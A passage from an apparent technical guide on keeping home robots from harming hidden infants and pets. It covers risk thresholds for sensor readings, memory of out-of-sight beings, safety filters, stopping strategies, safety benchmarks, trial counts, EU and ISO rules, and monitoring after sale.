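With only the camera reading, the risk is still about twice the threshold, so the robot shouldn't empty the basket yet. A clear reading from the heat sensor brings the risk well below the threshold.

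Alarms are much less reliable than clear readings. The camera raises an alarm for 1,800 of the cats and for 49,900 empty baskets, so only about one alarm in 29 is for a cat. The robot should still act on every alarm, because 1 in 29 is far above 1 in 10,000.

The robot's initial estimate of the chance that the cat is in the basket matters as much as its sensors. If this cat is in the basket one time in 20, two readings that detect no cat leave a risk of about 1 in 3,500 that it is there. If the robot saw the cat climb in earlier and there is an even chance that it has left, the same readings leave a risk of about 1 in 190. In both cases the robot has to look inside.

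### How the calculation goes wrong

The table's figures are right only if the heat sensor is as good at finding cats the camera missed as it is at finding others. But a thick towel can hide a cat from both. Of every 100 hidden cats, the camera misses ten and the heat sensor five. If these failures are unrelated, both sensors miss the same cat only once in 200 cases. If the heat sensor's five are all among the camera's ten, it happens ten times in 200. The risk when neither sensor detects a cat is then about 1 in 9,300, which is too high for the robot to go ahead.

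A builder can measure this overlap by testing both sensors on the same hidden animals, or on warm, breathing dummies, and calculating the share of the camera's misses that the heat sensor also misses. With the figures above, two clear readings are enough only if that share is below about 46%.

Repeated readings from one sensor overlap even more. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, point out that a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next. If the robot treated ten clear camera frames as independent, it would calculate a risk of about 1 in 3 trillion, but the real risk is still about 1 in 4,700 if the towel hides the cat equally well in every frame.

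A model's score may also not be a true probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 2% of the baskets that score 0.02 contain an animal. The training methods in the previous section can make scores less accurate by showing the model far too many baskets that contain animals or by penalising misses more heavily. Scores that are too low are more dangerous than scores that are too high, which cause needless stops. Suppose a model gives tightly packed baskets a score of 1 in 50,000 when 1 in 2,000 of them holds a kitten. The robot would go ahead at five times the acceptable risk, and it couldn't detect the error from its own calculation.

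It is safer to treat the model's output as either alarm or no alarm, measure how often each occurs with and without an animal, and use those rates in the calculation. The section "Testing a robot before it enters a home" covers how large such a test must be.

The formula is also impractical when the harm is extreme. For a baby, a ratio of 100 million might seem too low, but even that would require the risk to be below 1 in 100 million, which no household sensor could establish. A flat rule is better for actions that could kill, such as a rule that the robot must not start the washing machine unless it has put in every item separately and checked the drum. A flat rule also avoids the trade-off between rewards and damage penalties. The robot can then use the threshold for smaller decisions, such as whether to push the basket aside.

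### Remembering a hidden being

Unless the robot records that the cat climbed in, it can't use that information. KitKat and the woman under the Cruise car were both in danger because a car moved without accounting for someone it could no longer sense.

*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeMem, a planning system that keeps such a record for objects. It stores each object the robot has seen, along with relationships such as "in", "on" and "near", and keeps the entry when the object drops out of view. Before each action, a language model reads the stored record and can prompt the planner to reconsider. In one example, a robot is about to water a plant beside a power strip that it saw earlier but can no longer see.

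Li and colleagues tested SafeMem on simulated household tasks, using a single camera on the robot. SafeMem completed 59% of tasks safely, compared with 21% for a version without the stored record and 0% for the basic planner. Counting both safe and unsafe completions, SafeMem finished 79% of tasks and the version without the record finished 75%, so the record mainly improved safety.

The hazards in these tests, such as electricity, fire and spoiled food, stay where they are, but a cat moves and is harder to track. SafeMem also deletes the stored relationships between an object the robot has just handled and anything out of view, because the handling may have changed them. Under that rule, the robot would delete its record that the cat is in the basket as soon as it carried the basket to the washing machine. The builder should reverse the rule for living beings, so that the robot keeps the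 cat recorded as in the basket until it has evidence that the cat got out.

Tsai and colleagues ask what should count as such evidence. They propose storing each restriction together with the thing it protects, the evidence behind it and the evidence that would lift it. If the evidence for lifting a restriction is missing or out of date, the restriction stays. They also distinguish between attempting an action, completing it and confirming its physical effect. For example, a robot that has rinsed a paint-covered cloth still has to check that the cloth is clean. The table applies this approach to a cat that the robot saw climb into the basket.

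| Evidence | Does it lift the restriction? |
|---|---|
| The robot sees the same cat in the kitchen | Yes, if it can tell this cat from others in the home and has watched the basket since |
| The robot takes out every item and sees the bottom | Yes |
| A person looks inside and confirms that the basket is empty | Yes |
| The camera finds no cat on top of the laundry | No; the cat was already out of sight |
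| An hour has passed | No; cats can sleep for hours |
| The robot's log lists "check basket" as done | No; the check may have failed, or the cat may have returned |
| Someone tells the robot to hurry up | No |

Even good evidence goes out of date. If the robot inspects the basket and then leaves to answer the door, the cat can climb back in, so the robot has to look again.

The last row is about authority. Tsai and colleagues argue that an owner's restriction, a guest's request and the model's own guess shouldn't carry equal weight, even though all three may reach a robot as language. An instruction to do the laundry expresses what someone wants, but it isn't evidence of where the cat is. A small child who calls out that the cat has gone may be mistaken, so the robot should still check.

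### From a rule to a movement

One way to enforce a restriction on the robot is a safety filter, a separate component that checks each intended movement and changes or blocks any that would break the restriction. CORE, the method whose trials Tsai and colleagues cite, builds its filter in three steps while the robot moves around.

First, a VLM looks at the camera image and writes rules such as "avoid the area around the wet-floor sign". Second, another model finds the sign in the image, and the software uses depth readings to mark the area on a map of 20 cm squares. Third, the filter calculates the robot's distance *h* from the edge of the permitted area and limits how quickly that distance may shrink:

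$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -0.25\,h$$

The robot may approach the edge at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres away. The filter selects the command closest to the planner's original that stays within this limit.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in 30 trials on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In half of them, the planner tried to take the robot somewhere it shouldn't go. CORE succeeded in 26. One failure came from an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route, three came from missed objects or misplaced boundaries, and none came from the filter itself. For comparison, a filter that only avoided obstacles allowed all the safe tasks but prevented none of the unsafe ones.

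These results support spending more effort on perception than on the filter's mathematics, but they don't show that CORE could protect a cat. In these experiments, CORE treated a square as safe if at least half of the observations there were safe, so a square could pass even if 40% of the observations had shown a cat. CORE also aimed to guarantee that 90% of journeys would be safe, which is much too low for a home with a baby.

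The VLM can also be too slow. It took about four seconds to produce its rules, and in some simulated trials the correct rule arrived too late. A toddler walking at 1 metre per second covers 4 metres in that time. Tsai and colleagues suggest letting a fast layer react while a slower model works out what is happening. For a home robot, the fast layer could slow the arm whenever something moves unexpectedly, and the VLM could then determine whether a toddler or a curtain caused the movement. The fast layer also needs the restrictions already in force, or it may ignore the cat in the basket.

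A filter can also miss harm that happens without contact. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot moving a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher, so the arm keeps clear of the pitcher but still drags it off the table. A robot that pulls a blanket with a baby lying on it would make the same mistake.

### Slowing, checking, asking, stopping and retreating

CORE assumes that standing still is allowed, so its filter can always find a permitted command. That assumption is reasonable for a robot on the floor of an empty corridor, but a home robot needs a wider choice of responses.

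| Response | When it helps | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The robot doesn't yet know what is there | A slow squeeze can still crush |
| Look again | Another angle or sensor could settle the question | The check disturbs or injures the being |
| Ask | Somebody nearby can look | The person guesses, or nobody answers |
| Stop | The robot's movement is the danger | The robot traps someone or leaves them unsupported |
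| Retreat | The robot is too close and its way back is clear | It backs over a cat or drags someone who is holding on |

An unsure robot should usually slow down first because this leaves its other options open. Suppose an arm takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. At 0.5 metres per second it travels about 12 cm before it stops, but at 0.1 metres per second it travels only 2 cm.

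Looking again is worth the effort even when the risk is already low. Suppose that gently lifting the towel is a twentieth as bad as a needless stop and almost always reveals a cat if one is there. If harming the cat is again counted as 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should lift the towel at any risk above about 1 in 200,000. The risk is still 1 in 93,000 after both sensors have found nothing, so the robot should lift it even then. The second look has to differ from the first, for example by using another angle or moving the towel, or it will probably repeat the same mistake.

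If the robot asks a person, it should ask "Could you look in the basket?" rather than "Is the cat in the basket?", because a person in the next room might answer the second question by guessing. If nobody answers, the robot can postpone the laundry. Tsai and colleagues call this safe non-completion, meaning that the robot doesn't finish the task but still protects the being at risk.

Stopping is more complicated when the robot is carrying something. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. When the software took the water's movement into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees instead of 22.3. If the water is hot and a child is nearby, the extra 0.14 seconds could prevent a scald, provided the robot starts braking early enough to avoid hitting the child.

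The danger is greater if the robot is lifting a person. If a sensor fails while a care robot is moving someone from a bed to a wheelchair and the arms freeze, the person may hang with their weight on their ribs or slide slowly out of the robot's grip. If the power cuts out and the arms go limp, or if the robot pulls its arms away, the person falls. The robot should keep supporting the person and lower them slowly onto the nearest safe surface, so it must have identified that surface before it begins the lift. It also needs enough reserve power to lower them, and a manual release for a carer to use if the robot can't finish.

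If a robot closes its hand around a bundle of towels and feels something struggle, it should open its fingers, because stopping in place would keep up the squeeze. But if it has already lifted the bundle, it should put it down first. The builder therefore can't rely on a single emergency stop for every situation.

### Two-legged robots

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version of the company's humanoid, Digit, had its safety controller outside the robot and would fall if communication failed. The company later put a safety computer on board and added a controlled stop before the power cuts out.

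Even a controlled stop doesn't work from every position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define how safely a robot can stop from a given state *x*:

$$V(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches a stable pose in time, without a failure on the way} \mid \text{stop begins at } x)$$

Failures include falls and forbidden collisions. To estimate *V*, Sun and colleagues run the stopping routine from many simulated states, record whether it succeeds, and train a neural network to predict the result. If the prediction drops below a chosen level, the robot automatically begins to stop while it can still do so safely.

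This design is sensible, but a care robot would need a different definition of success. In this version, the robot finishes standing with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body. If it did this while lifting a patient, it would drop them, but the stop could still count as successful. The builder would have to add supporting the patient to the conditions for success and rerun the simulations.

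A humanoid robot can't stop safely from some states. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes software that decides whether a humanoid should still try to stop or switch to a way of falling. In simulation, the humanoid stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 unfamiliar starting states. It failed in about 6,500 cases, so a home humanoid also has to keep its distance from people unless it needs to be close.

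### A vacuum cleaner for ladybirds and a humanoid that sits down

Oliver Bendel, a professor at the FHNW School of Business in Switzerland, designed LADYBIRD, a prototype robot vacuum cleaner. According to Innovation Toronto, it identifies ladybirds by their colouring and stops until they have moved on. The owner can set which insects it spares.

Bendel plans such machines with annotated decision trees, in which a note gives the moral reason for each choice. He told Digital Trends that this makes the assumptions explicit. An owner or a regulator can read the tree and object to a particular branch, which would be much harder with a neural network.

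The owner's setting in effect determines *H* for each kind of insect. If harming an ant is only a tenth as bad as a needless stop, the robot stops only when it is at least about 91% sure that it has found an ant. If harming a ladybird is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is about 1%. There is no obvious reason to think that ladybirds feel more than other beetles, so this preference probably reflects what people like. It does ladybirds no harm, but the setting would be unacceptable if it let an owner exclude a neighbour's cat from protection.

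Robophilosophy's *Robots that Spare Animals* describes HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a later prototype mower from Bendel's group that combines two sensors. When its thermal camera detects something warm, the mower uses image recognition to check whether it is a hedgehog, with a lamp to help at night. This means the mower runs image recognition less often, but it never checks anything the thermal camera misses, such as a tortoise on a cool lawn.

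Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot for factories and warehouses, in September 2026. Earlier versions worked behind barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the new robot uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also warns people with lights or sounds before it moves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The robot can also move aside, and Agility's chief technology officer told Ars Technica that its response depends on what kind of human presence it detects.

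The robot isn't afraid, despite the headline. A standing humanoid can topple, and one closer to the ground has less far to fall. LADYBIRD is already on the floor, so it can stand still.

Digit's response suits adults in a warehouse, but it could be dangerous in a home. If a cat is lying at the robot's feet when a person walks in, kneeling could crush the cat. A toddler may also run towards a robot that has just knelt to their height. A home version would have to check the floor before kneeling, and step back when that is safer. Agility expects homes to require more advanced technology and much stronger evidence than factories.

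Some of Agility's other precautions would transfer more easily. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager stop the robot at once, and sensing that extends beyond the robot's body. In a home, a similar button would let a visitor stop the robot without knowing its commands, and a sensor in the laundry room could record that the cat had gone in. The kind of stop the button triggers should depend on what the robot is holding.

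### When protections conflict

The robot can usually protect everyone by leaving the task unfinished, but occasionally it can't. For example, a robot carrying a pan of boiling water may have a toddler in front of it and a dog behind it, with no time to put the pan down.

One proposal is to rank the rules in advance. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, created 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards fewer. In one ranking, avoiding harm to humans comes first, followed by animals and then robots. The lowest rule gets a weight of 1, and each higher rule gets

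$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of rules, with rule 1 ranked highest, and β is the smallest difference that counts. With β = 0.01, the weights are 1 for robots, 200 for animals and 20,200 for humans. An improvement of one percentage point on the human rule therefore adds 202, slightly more than the combined 201 from perfect scores on the other two rules.

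A robot can apply a clear ranking quickly, people can inspect it, and no number of smashed plates can outweigh harm to a child. Training for the task alone doesn't produce anything like this ranking. In the standard trolley problem, an agent that learned only to reach its goal scored 0.04 out of 1 under the ranking, worse than the 0.30 for random actions. An agent that also received a penalty for moral violations scored 0.94. But in a different dilemma, random actions scored 0.96 and beat a method designed to respect safety limits, so a high score doesn't always mean that an agent has learned anything about morality.

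If the ranking treats any harm to a human as worse than any harm to an animal, the robot would run over a dog to spare a person a bruise. The builder could avoid this by ranking harms by severity first, and by species only when the severity is equal. Preventing a dog's death would then come before preventing a person's bruise, but saving a person's life would still come before saving the dog's. But the robot would then have to predict injuries, and some people would reject any order that puts a human life above an animal's in every case.

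Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent tragic dilemmas, in which two duties are equally strong. If the robot can catch only one of two falling children, ranking humans above animals doesn't help it choose. It should catch whichever child it is more likely to save, and certainly shouldn't favour the owner's child over a guest's.

Using a ranking also requires the robot to recognize what it sees. The simulated agents received each character's type as part of their input, so they never had to tell a baby from a doll. A real robot that mistook a baby for a doll would rank it last and could sacrifice it to save a dog. A robot that is unsure what something is should therefore treat it as the highest-ranked thing it could realistically be.

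A robot carrying a pan of boiling water may be able to tip it toward a side where nobody is standing. Builders will prevent more injuries by having the robot cover the pan and move slowly, or not carry boiling water at all when a toddler is in the room, than by perfecting its ranking of which people and animals to protect first.

### The cost of caution

A cautious robot can become so annoying that its owner disables the protection. In the laundry example, about 7% of baskets without a cat set off at least one of the two sensors. A household that washes five baskets a week would get about 18 false alarms a year but would have a cat in the basket only about once every two years, so only one alarm in 36 would be real.

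An owner who has seen dozens of false alarms may start pressing "continue" without looking. If the two sensors' failures are unrelated, together they miss only one hidden cat in 200. But if the owner dismisses even a tenth of the alarms without looking, the robot will empty about one in ten of the baskets that hold a cat, and most of the benefit of the second sensor is lost.

Makers may also weaken the protection, as Uber did with its one-second delay. SafeMem has a setting for how often the planner follows a warning, which Li and colleagues added so that the planner and the warning system wouldn't block each other forever. At 0.9, the planner would ignore one warning in ten at random. That may be tolerable for warnings about a dusty shelf, but a warning about a cat should lead to a check or a question to the owner.

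This changes the calculation at the start of the section, because a needless stop does more harm than wasting a minute. Suppose each one adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that the owner turns off the checks for a year. Without the checks, the robot would harm about one cat every two years, which makes a year without them about as bad as 5,200 wasted minutes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that is as bad as 5.2 wasted minutes. Adding this to the minute each stop already wastes raises the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,600. The robot could then empty the basket after the camera reading alone.

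A maker could misuse the argument that stops irritate people to justify a careless robot. But the maker also decides how irritating a stop is, and making stops less irritating is better than accepting more risk. If the robot is unsure what is under a towel in a basket, it can lift the towel itself. It can also send the owner a photograph of whatever it is unsure about and do another job while it waits. Any override should apply to only one basket, and only after somebody has looked inside, and the protection should turn back on automatically.

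## Testing a robot before it enters a home

After choosing the sensors, the vision model and the rule for acting when the robot is unsure, a builder still has to test whether they work together. Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing models, cover parts of that test. Their methods are worth borrowing, but few of their items put an infant or an animal in the robot's way.

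### What current benchmarks measure

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a VLM watching a robot would warn of danger in time. It used 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous in a home, some from a simulator and some from an AI video generator. For each video, annotators marked when the action first headed towards danger and when harm became very likely. A warning earned full marks if it came after the first moment and at least 200 milliseconds before the second. Later warnings earned less, and warnings before the first moment earned nothing. The table shows four of the 16 models, including the one with the highest score.

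| Model | Flagged as dangerous | Warned too early | Warned at the right time | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97% | 54% | 22% | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89% | 47% | 18% | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 38% | 14% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 67% | 15% | 18.4 |

The first column means little by itself, because every video was dangerous and a model that always raised the alarm would score 100%. The scores may also slightly understate the models' performance. Pairs of annotators initially differed by an average of 1.1 seconds on when the danger began, so some of the warnings counted as early may have been reasonable.

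One of the videos shows why a test has to include the robot's body. A robot watering a plant spilled water towards a radio. A warning system that Pu and colleagues had built detected the spill at 2.33 seconds, before the water reached the radio at 2.60 seconds, so a test of the model alone would have counted as a success. But because of delays elsewhere in the system, the robot didn't stop until 3.89 seconds.

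In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs on pairs of tasks that need almost the same movement but only one of which is safe, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained four VLAs only on the safe tasks, and as the models improved at those, they also improved at the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby, a VLA called π0 completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the dangerous ones.

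Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and backs away. Afterwards, π0 completed 83% of the safe handovers and none of the dangerous ones. Across five kinds of task, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe ones stayed at about 47%. This is encouraging, but the instructions named the objects involved, so the robot didn't have to notice a baby that nobody had mentioned.

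The paired design also reveals robots that seem safe only because they are clumsy. In simulation, a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT completed 13% of the dangerous handovers and the same share of the safe ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot reached the point where harm was imminent. In simulation, π0 got that far in 94% of the dangerous handovers, although it completed only 67%.

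*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM to judge whether an ordinary instruction is dangerous in a particular room, such as heating food in a microwave when the bowl is metal. The model first draws boxes around the things the robot will handle and anything nearby that could make the task unsafe, then gives its verdict. The test set had 512 unsafe and 272 safe pictures. It is also called HomeSafe-Bench, but it is unrelated to the video benchmark of the same name.

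| Model | Unsafe pictures flagged | Correct danger named | Safe pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard-8B | 91% | 75% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 61% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 39% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before the training | 68% | 33% | 33% |

GPT-4o mini flagged almost as many unsafe pictures as HomeGuard, but it often named the wrong danger and also flagged more than half of the safe pictures. A robot needs to identify the right danger, because moving a metal bowl doesn't help if the problem is a cat in the microwave. The figures for naming the danger are less certain than the others, because another AI model judged the answers, and that model had also written the reasoning examples used to train HomeGuard.

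### Noticing a danger and planning around it

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can recognise a danger and still plan badly. It tested nine language models using written descriptions of homes. In one test, the models judged whether each of 1,000 single actions was safe. In the other, they planned 243 longer household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in homes with about 12 possible hazards each. A plan passed only if it completed the task without triggering any hazard.

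| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Tasks completed safely, basic prompt | Tasks completed safely, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

The better prompts included examples of safe plans and general safety advice. For Gemini and Claude, the best prompt also included an instruction to check the plan for hazards before carrying it out.

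Part of the gap between the first column and the others arises because a task with several hazards gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that avoided each of 12 hazards 98% of the time would avoid all of them only about 78% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini recognised nearly all the unsafe actions when asked about them one at a time, yet dealt with only about 70% of the hazards it encountered, even with the best prompt. A planner could likewise answer correctly that nobody should tip out a basket with a cat in it, then tip it out partway through doing the laundry.

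*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested five older VLMs on 1,350 dangerous instructions in simulated rooms. The models correctly named at least 95% of the relevant objects, but this doesn't show that they noticed the danger. GPT-4o refused 85% of the instructions to harm a person, such as by poisoning a drink, while Gemini 2.0 Flash refused only 32%.

All the models tested in these benchmarks are older than the leading models in December 2026, so a new robot might do better. The choice of test items is a more lasting problem.

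### Who gets hurt in the benchmarks

| Benchmark | Test items | People as victims | Animals as victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HazardArena | 51 tasks | 3 by direct contact, 2 of them babies; 7 through food or drink | 5, all through food or water |
| AGENTSAFE | 1,350 dangerous instructions | 450, all deliberate | No category |
| HomeSafe-Bench | 438 videos | 3 of 4 danger categories | No category |
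| HomeGuard | 784 pictures | 4 of 33 safety principles mention children | 1 of 33 mentions pets |
| CAPSafe | 1,000 actions and 243 tasks | Injury is 1 of 5 hazard categories | No category |

Only the first two rows count individual victims. The others show which kinds of harm the benchmark's designers considered, and animals are nearly absent. AGENTSAFE defines everything in the room except people and the robot as part of the environment, so a cat would be in the same category as household objects.

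None of HazardArena's 51 tasks involves a being that is covered or out of sight, and Lu and colleagues leave the risks from moving people to future work. A robot could therefore do very well on these benchmarks and still put a cat hidden in the laundry into the washing machine.

### A test grid

A builder can fill this gap by testing each kind of being in each state that makes it hard to detect. Four kinds and four states give 16 test conditions.

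| | Moving | Still | Partly covered | Hidden after being seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Crawls towards the arm | Sleeps in a cot | Only the hair shows above a blanket | Crawls behind a curtain |
| Adult | Reaches across the robot | Lies on the floor | One arm sticks out of the bedding | Sits down behind a sofa |
| Cat | Walks past the basket | Sleeps on a jumper | Tail sticks out from a towel | Climbs in under the laundry |
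| Small pet | Hamster runs along a shelf | Tortoise has its head drawn in | Tortoise is half under a cushion | Hamster crawls into a sleeve |

Each condition also needs a matched lookalike, such as a doll in the same cot or a toy cat under the same towel. For the moving conditions, a motor can drive the toy along the animal's path. The builder should include empty cots and baskets too, because otherwise a robot that refused to do anything would get a perfect score.

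In the last column, the time between when the being disappears and when the robot next acts should vary from a few seconds to an hour. Some trials should give the robot another job in between, which might make it lose its record of the being. In the rows for people, the builder should vary age, skin tone, posture and aids such as wheelchairs, because detectors can miss some groups more often than others.

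The builder has to define failure before the trials begin. HazardArena's idea of recording imminent harm works well here. For the basket, a trial could fail if, before finding the cat, the robot closed its gripper on a bundle or tipped the basket far enough for things to slide out. It would also fail if the robot stopped too late. If the robot dropped an empty-looking towel and gave up before reaching the cat, the trial should count as neither a pass nor a failure.

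### Recordings and dummies

To avoid putting a real infant within reach of an untested robot, the builder can test recognition and movement separately, then check that the two work together.

Recordings of real beings are best for testing recognition. The builder mounts the robot's cameras, radar and other sensors on a stand with no arm and records infants asleep at home, with their parents present, and cats that have settled down by themselves. The builder then runs the recordings through the robot's software to see what the robot would have done, and can repeat this with every new version of the software without disturbing anyone again.

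A recording doesn't change in response to the robot's actions. If the software commands the robot to lift a towel, the recording doesn't show what is underneath. It also can't show whether the motors would have stopped in time.

Dummies are better for testing movement. A soft dummy with a heater, a moving chest and force sensors can measure how hard the robot squeezes and how long it takes to let go. HazardArena's supervisor had an emergency stop within reach during trials with the mannequin, and the power strip used in another task was disconnected from the mains. A home robot's builder needs similar precautions to protect the people running the test.

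A robot that is good at telling real babies from dolls may correctly recognise a test dummy as an object and handle it roughly. The builder can avoid this problem by feeding the robot's software detections from a recording, so that it registers the dummy as an infant, and testing only what the robot does next. Marking the rough handling as a failure instead would reward a robot for confusing dolls with babies. Training the robot to protect that particular dummy would be worse, since it might learn nothing about infants.

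To check the connection between the two parts, the builder can let a real cat walk behind a strong transparent screen that the arm can't reach past. The screen blocks heat, so this check works for ordinary cameras but not for thermal ones. For the rows about people, adult volunteers can walk behind the screen instead.

Even a very good dummy doesn't panic, scratch or wriggle into a sleeve, and its regular breathing is easier to detect than breathing that pauses. Its sensors can measure a force of 20 newtons on its ribs, but not whether that force would hurt a kitten or how much it would frighten one. Doctors and vets have to supply the limits for pain and fear.

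### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot fails in a share *p* of all trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A builder who wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. By the same rule, π0's 100 trials without a dangerous handover show only that its failure rate was probably below 3%.

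The builder needs 3,000 trials without a failure in each of the 16 conditions, or 48,000 in all. Dividing 3,000 trials among the conditions would give fewer than 190 each. Even if the robot never failed, that would show only that its failure rate in each condition is below about 1.6%. A robot that missed one hidden hamster in 100 would have about a 15% chance of completing that many hamster trials without a failure.

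At five minutes each, 48,000 physical trials would take 4,000 hours. Ten robots working eight hours a day could finish in 50 days, which is expensive but feasible for a company planning to sell thousands of robots. Lookalikes need fewer trials because a false alarm does much less harm than a miss. With 300 trials, a builder can measure a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within about 3.5 percentage points.

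A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would need about 4,700 trials. If the builder fixes the fault, the count has to restart from zero, because the earlier trials tested the unrepaired robot.

Independence is the hardest part to achieve with recordings. If 3,000 clips show only 30 cats, 100 clips each, a robot that can recognise those 30 cats may pass them all and still miss the neighbour's. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of clips by

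$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of clips per cat and ρ measures how similar the results are for clips of the same cat, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 clips are worth only about 275 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Filming many cats in many homes is therefore much more useful than filming one cat for longer.

### From one home to 100,000

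A failure rate that sounds tiny in a laboratory can hurt many animals once a robot is on sale. Suppose each home washes 300 baskets a year, one basket in 500 has a cat in it, and the robot misses 1% of those cats. The expected number of misses per home each year is

$$300 \times \frac{1}{500} \times 0.01 = 0.006$$

A single home would average more than 160 years between misses, but 100,000 homes would have about 600 misses a year in total.

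Even a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the lowest that 3,000 trials without a miss can support, would allow 60 misses a year. To expect fewer than one miss a year, the maker would need a rate below 1 in 60,000, and showing that would take about 180,000 trials without a miss for this condition alone. Not every miss would injure a cat, since the robot might lift the towel gently and the cat might jump out. Still, a maker can't rely on detection tests alone. The rule that the robot always checks the washing machine before starting it protects cats that the sensors miss, so the maker has to test that rule too.

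### Standards and law

The main international standard for these robots is ISO 13482 (2014), which covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. The maker has to identify the hazards, reduce them and verify that the protective measures work. The standard mainly concerns harm to people, but it also covers domestic animals and property where appropriate, and its term "safety-related objects" includes all three. It doesn't set a maximum rate at which a robot may fail to detect sleeping infants or hidden cats.

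ISO has been revising its standard for personal care robots to cover service robots in general. A builder should check which edition is in force before starting a design. The wider scope would cover more kinds of robot, but it wouldn't by itself set how well a robot must distinguish a cat from a towel.

ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance actively, such as humanoids. Its main concerns are stability and the safety of workers. A humanoid that met it could be safe around trained adults in a warehouse but never have been tested near a crawling baby.

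The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, aims to protect people and, where appropriate, domestic animals. Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed, guarded area or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. An independent body must assess systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. Makers may argue that this requirement doesn't cover a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

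The Machinery Regulation may not apply to every home robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner clearly fits that description, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry and lifts people does. The radio rules also require makers to protect the health and safety of people and domestic animals, so that duty would still apply to a robot outside the Machinery Regulation, but the more specific requirement to detect people and animals might not.

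None of these rules sets a passing score for recognition. Until one does, a buyer or care home can ask the maker for its results in each of the 16 conditions, including how many trials it ran and how many different infants and animals they involved.

### Monitoring after sale

Homes will contain animals, furniture and habits that no test included, so the maker has to keep looking for failures after the robot goes on sale. Injuries should be rare, and near misses can reveal the same faults sooner. The robot should log an event whenever:

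- it finds a being in a place that a sensor or model had just cleared
- it stops for a being later than it should have
- it feels an unexpected weight, warmth or struggle
- somebody presses the stop button, shouts or pulls something out of its way
- its record of a hidden being disappears without evidence that the being has left
- the owner dismisses an alarm, and whether anyone looked first

The first kind of event is the most informative, because it shows which beings one check misses and another catches. The maker also needs the total numbers of baskets and alarms to turn the events into rates.

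A log like this has a serious gap, because it omits any cat the robot never detects. Owners and vets need an easy way to report an injury, even if they aren't sure the robot caused it. The robot can also unpack a random sample of the baskets it judges to be clear. In the example of 100,000 homes, checking one cleared basket in 100 would mean about 300,000 extra checks a year and find about six of the 600 missed cats. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but engineers could study the sensor readings from each case.

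The household should be able to read its own log in plain language. By default, the maker should receive only the type of event, the software version and the sensor readings with images and sound removed. The maker should ask before taking a recording from someone's bedroom. In a care home, both the resident and the manager who bought the robot should have a say.

After a death or a serious injury, including an animal's, an independent investigator should get the full recording directly from the robot rather than through the maker, because officials didn't get a clear account from Cruise at first. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. National authorities can ask for the data to check that the machine complies, but the regulation doesn't give that right to the owner of an injured cat, so the maker should offer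 owners access in the contract.

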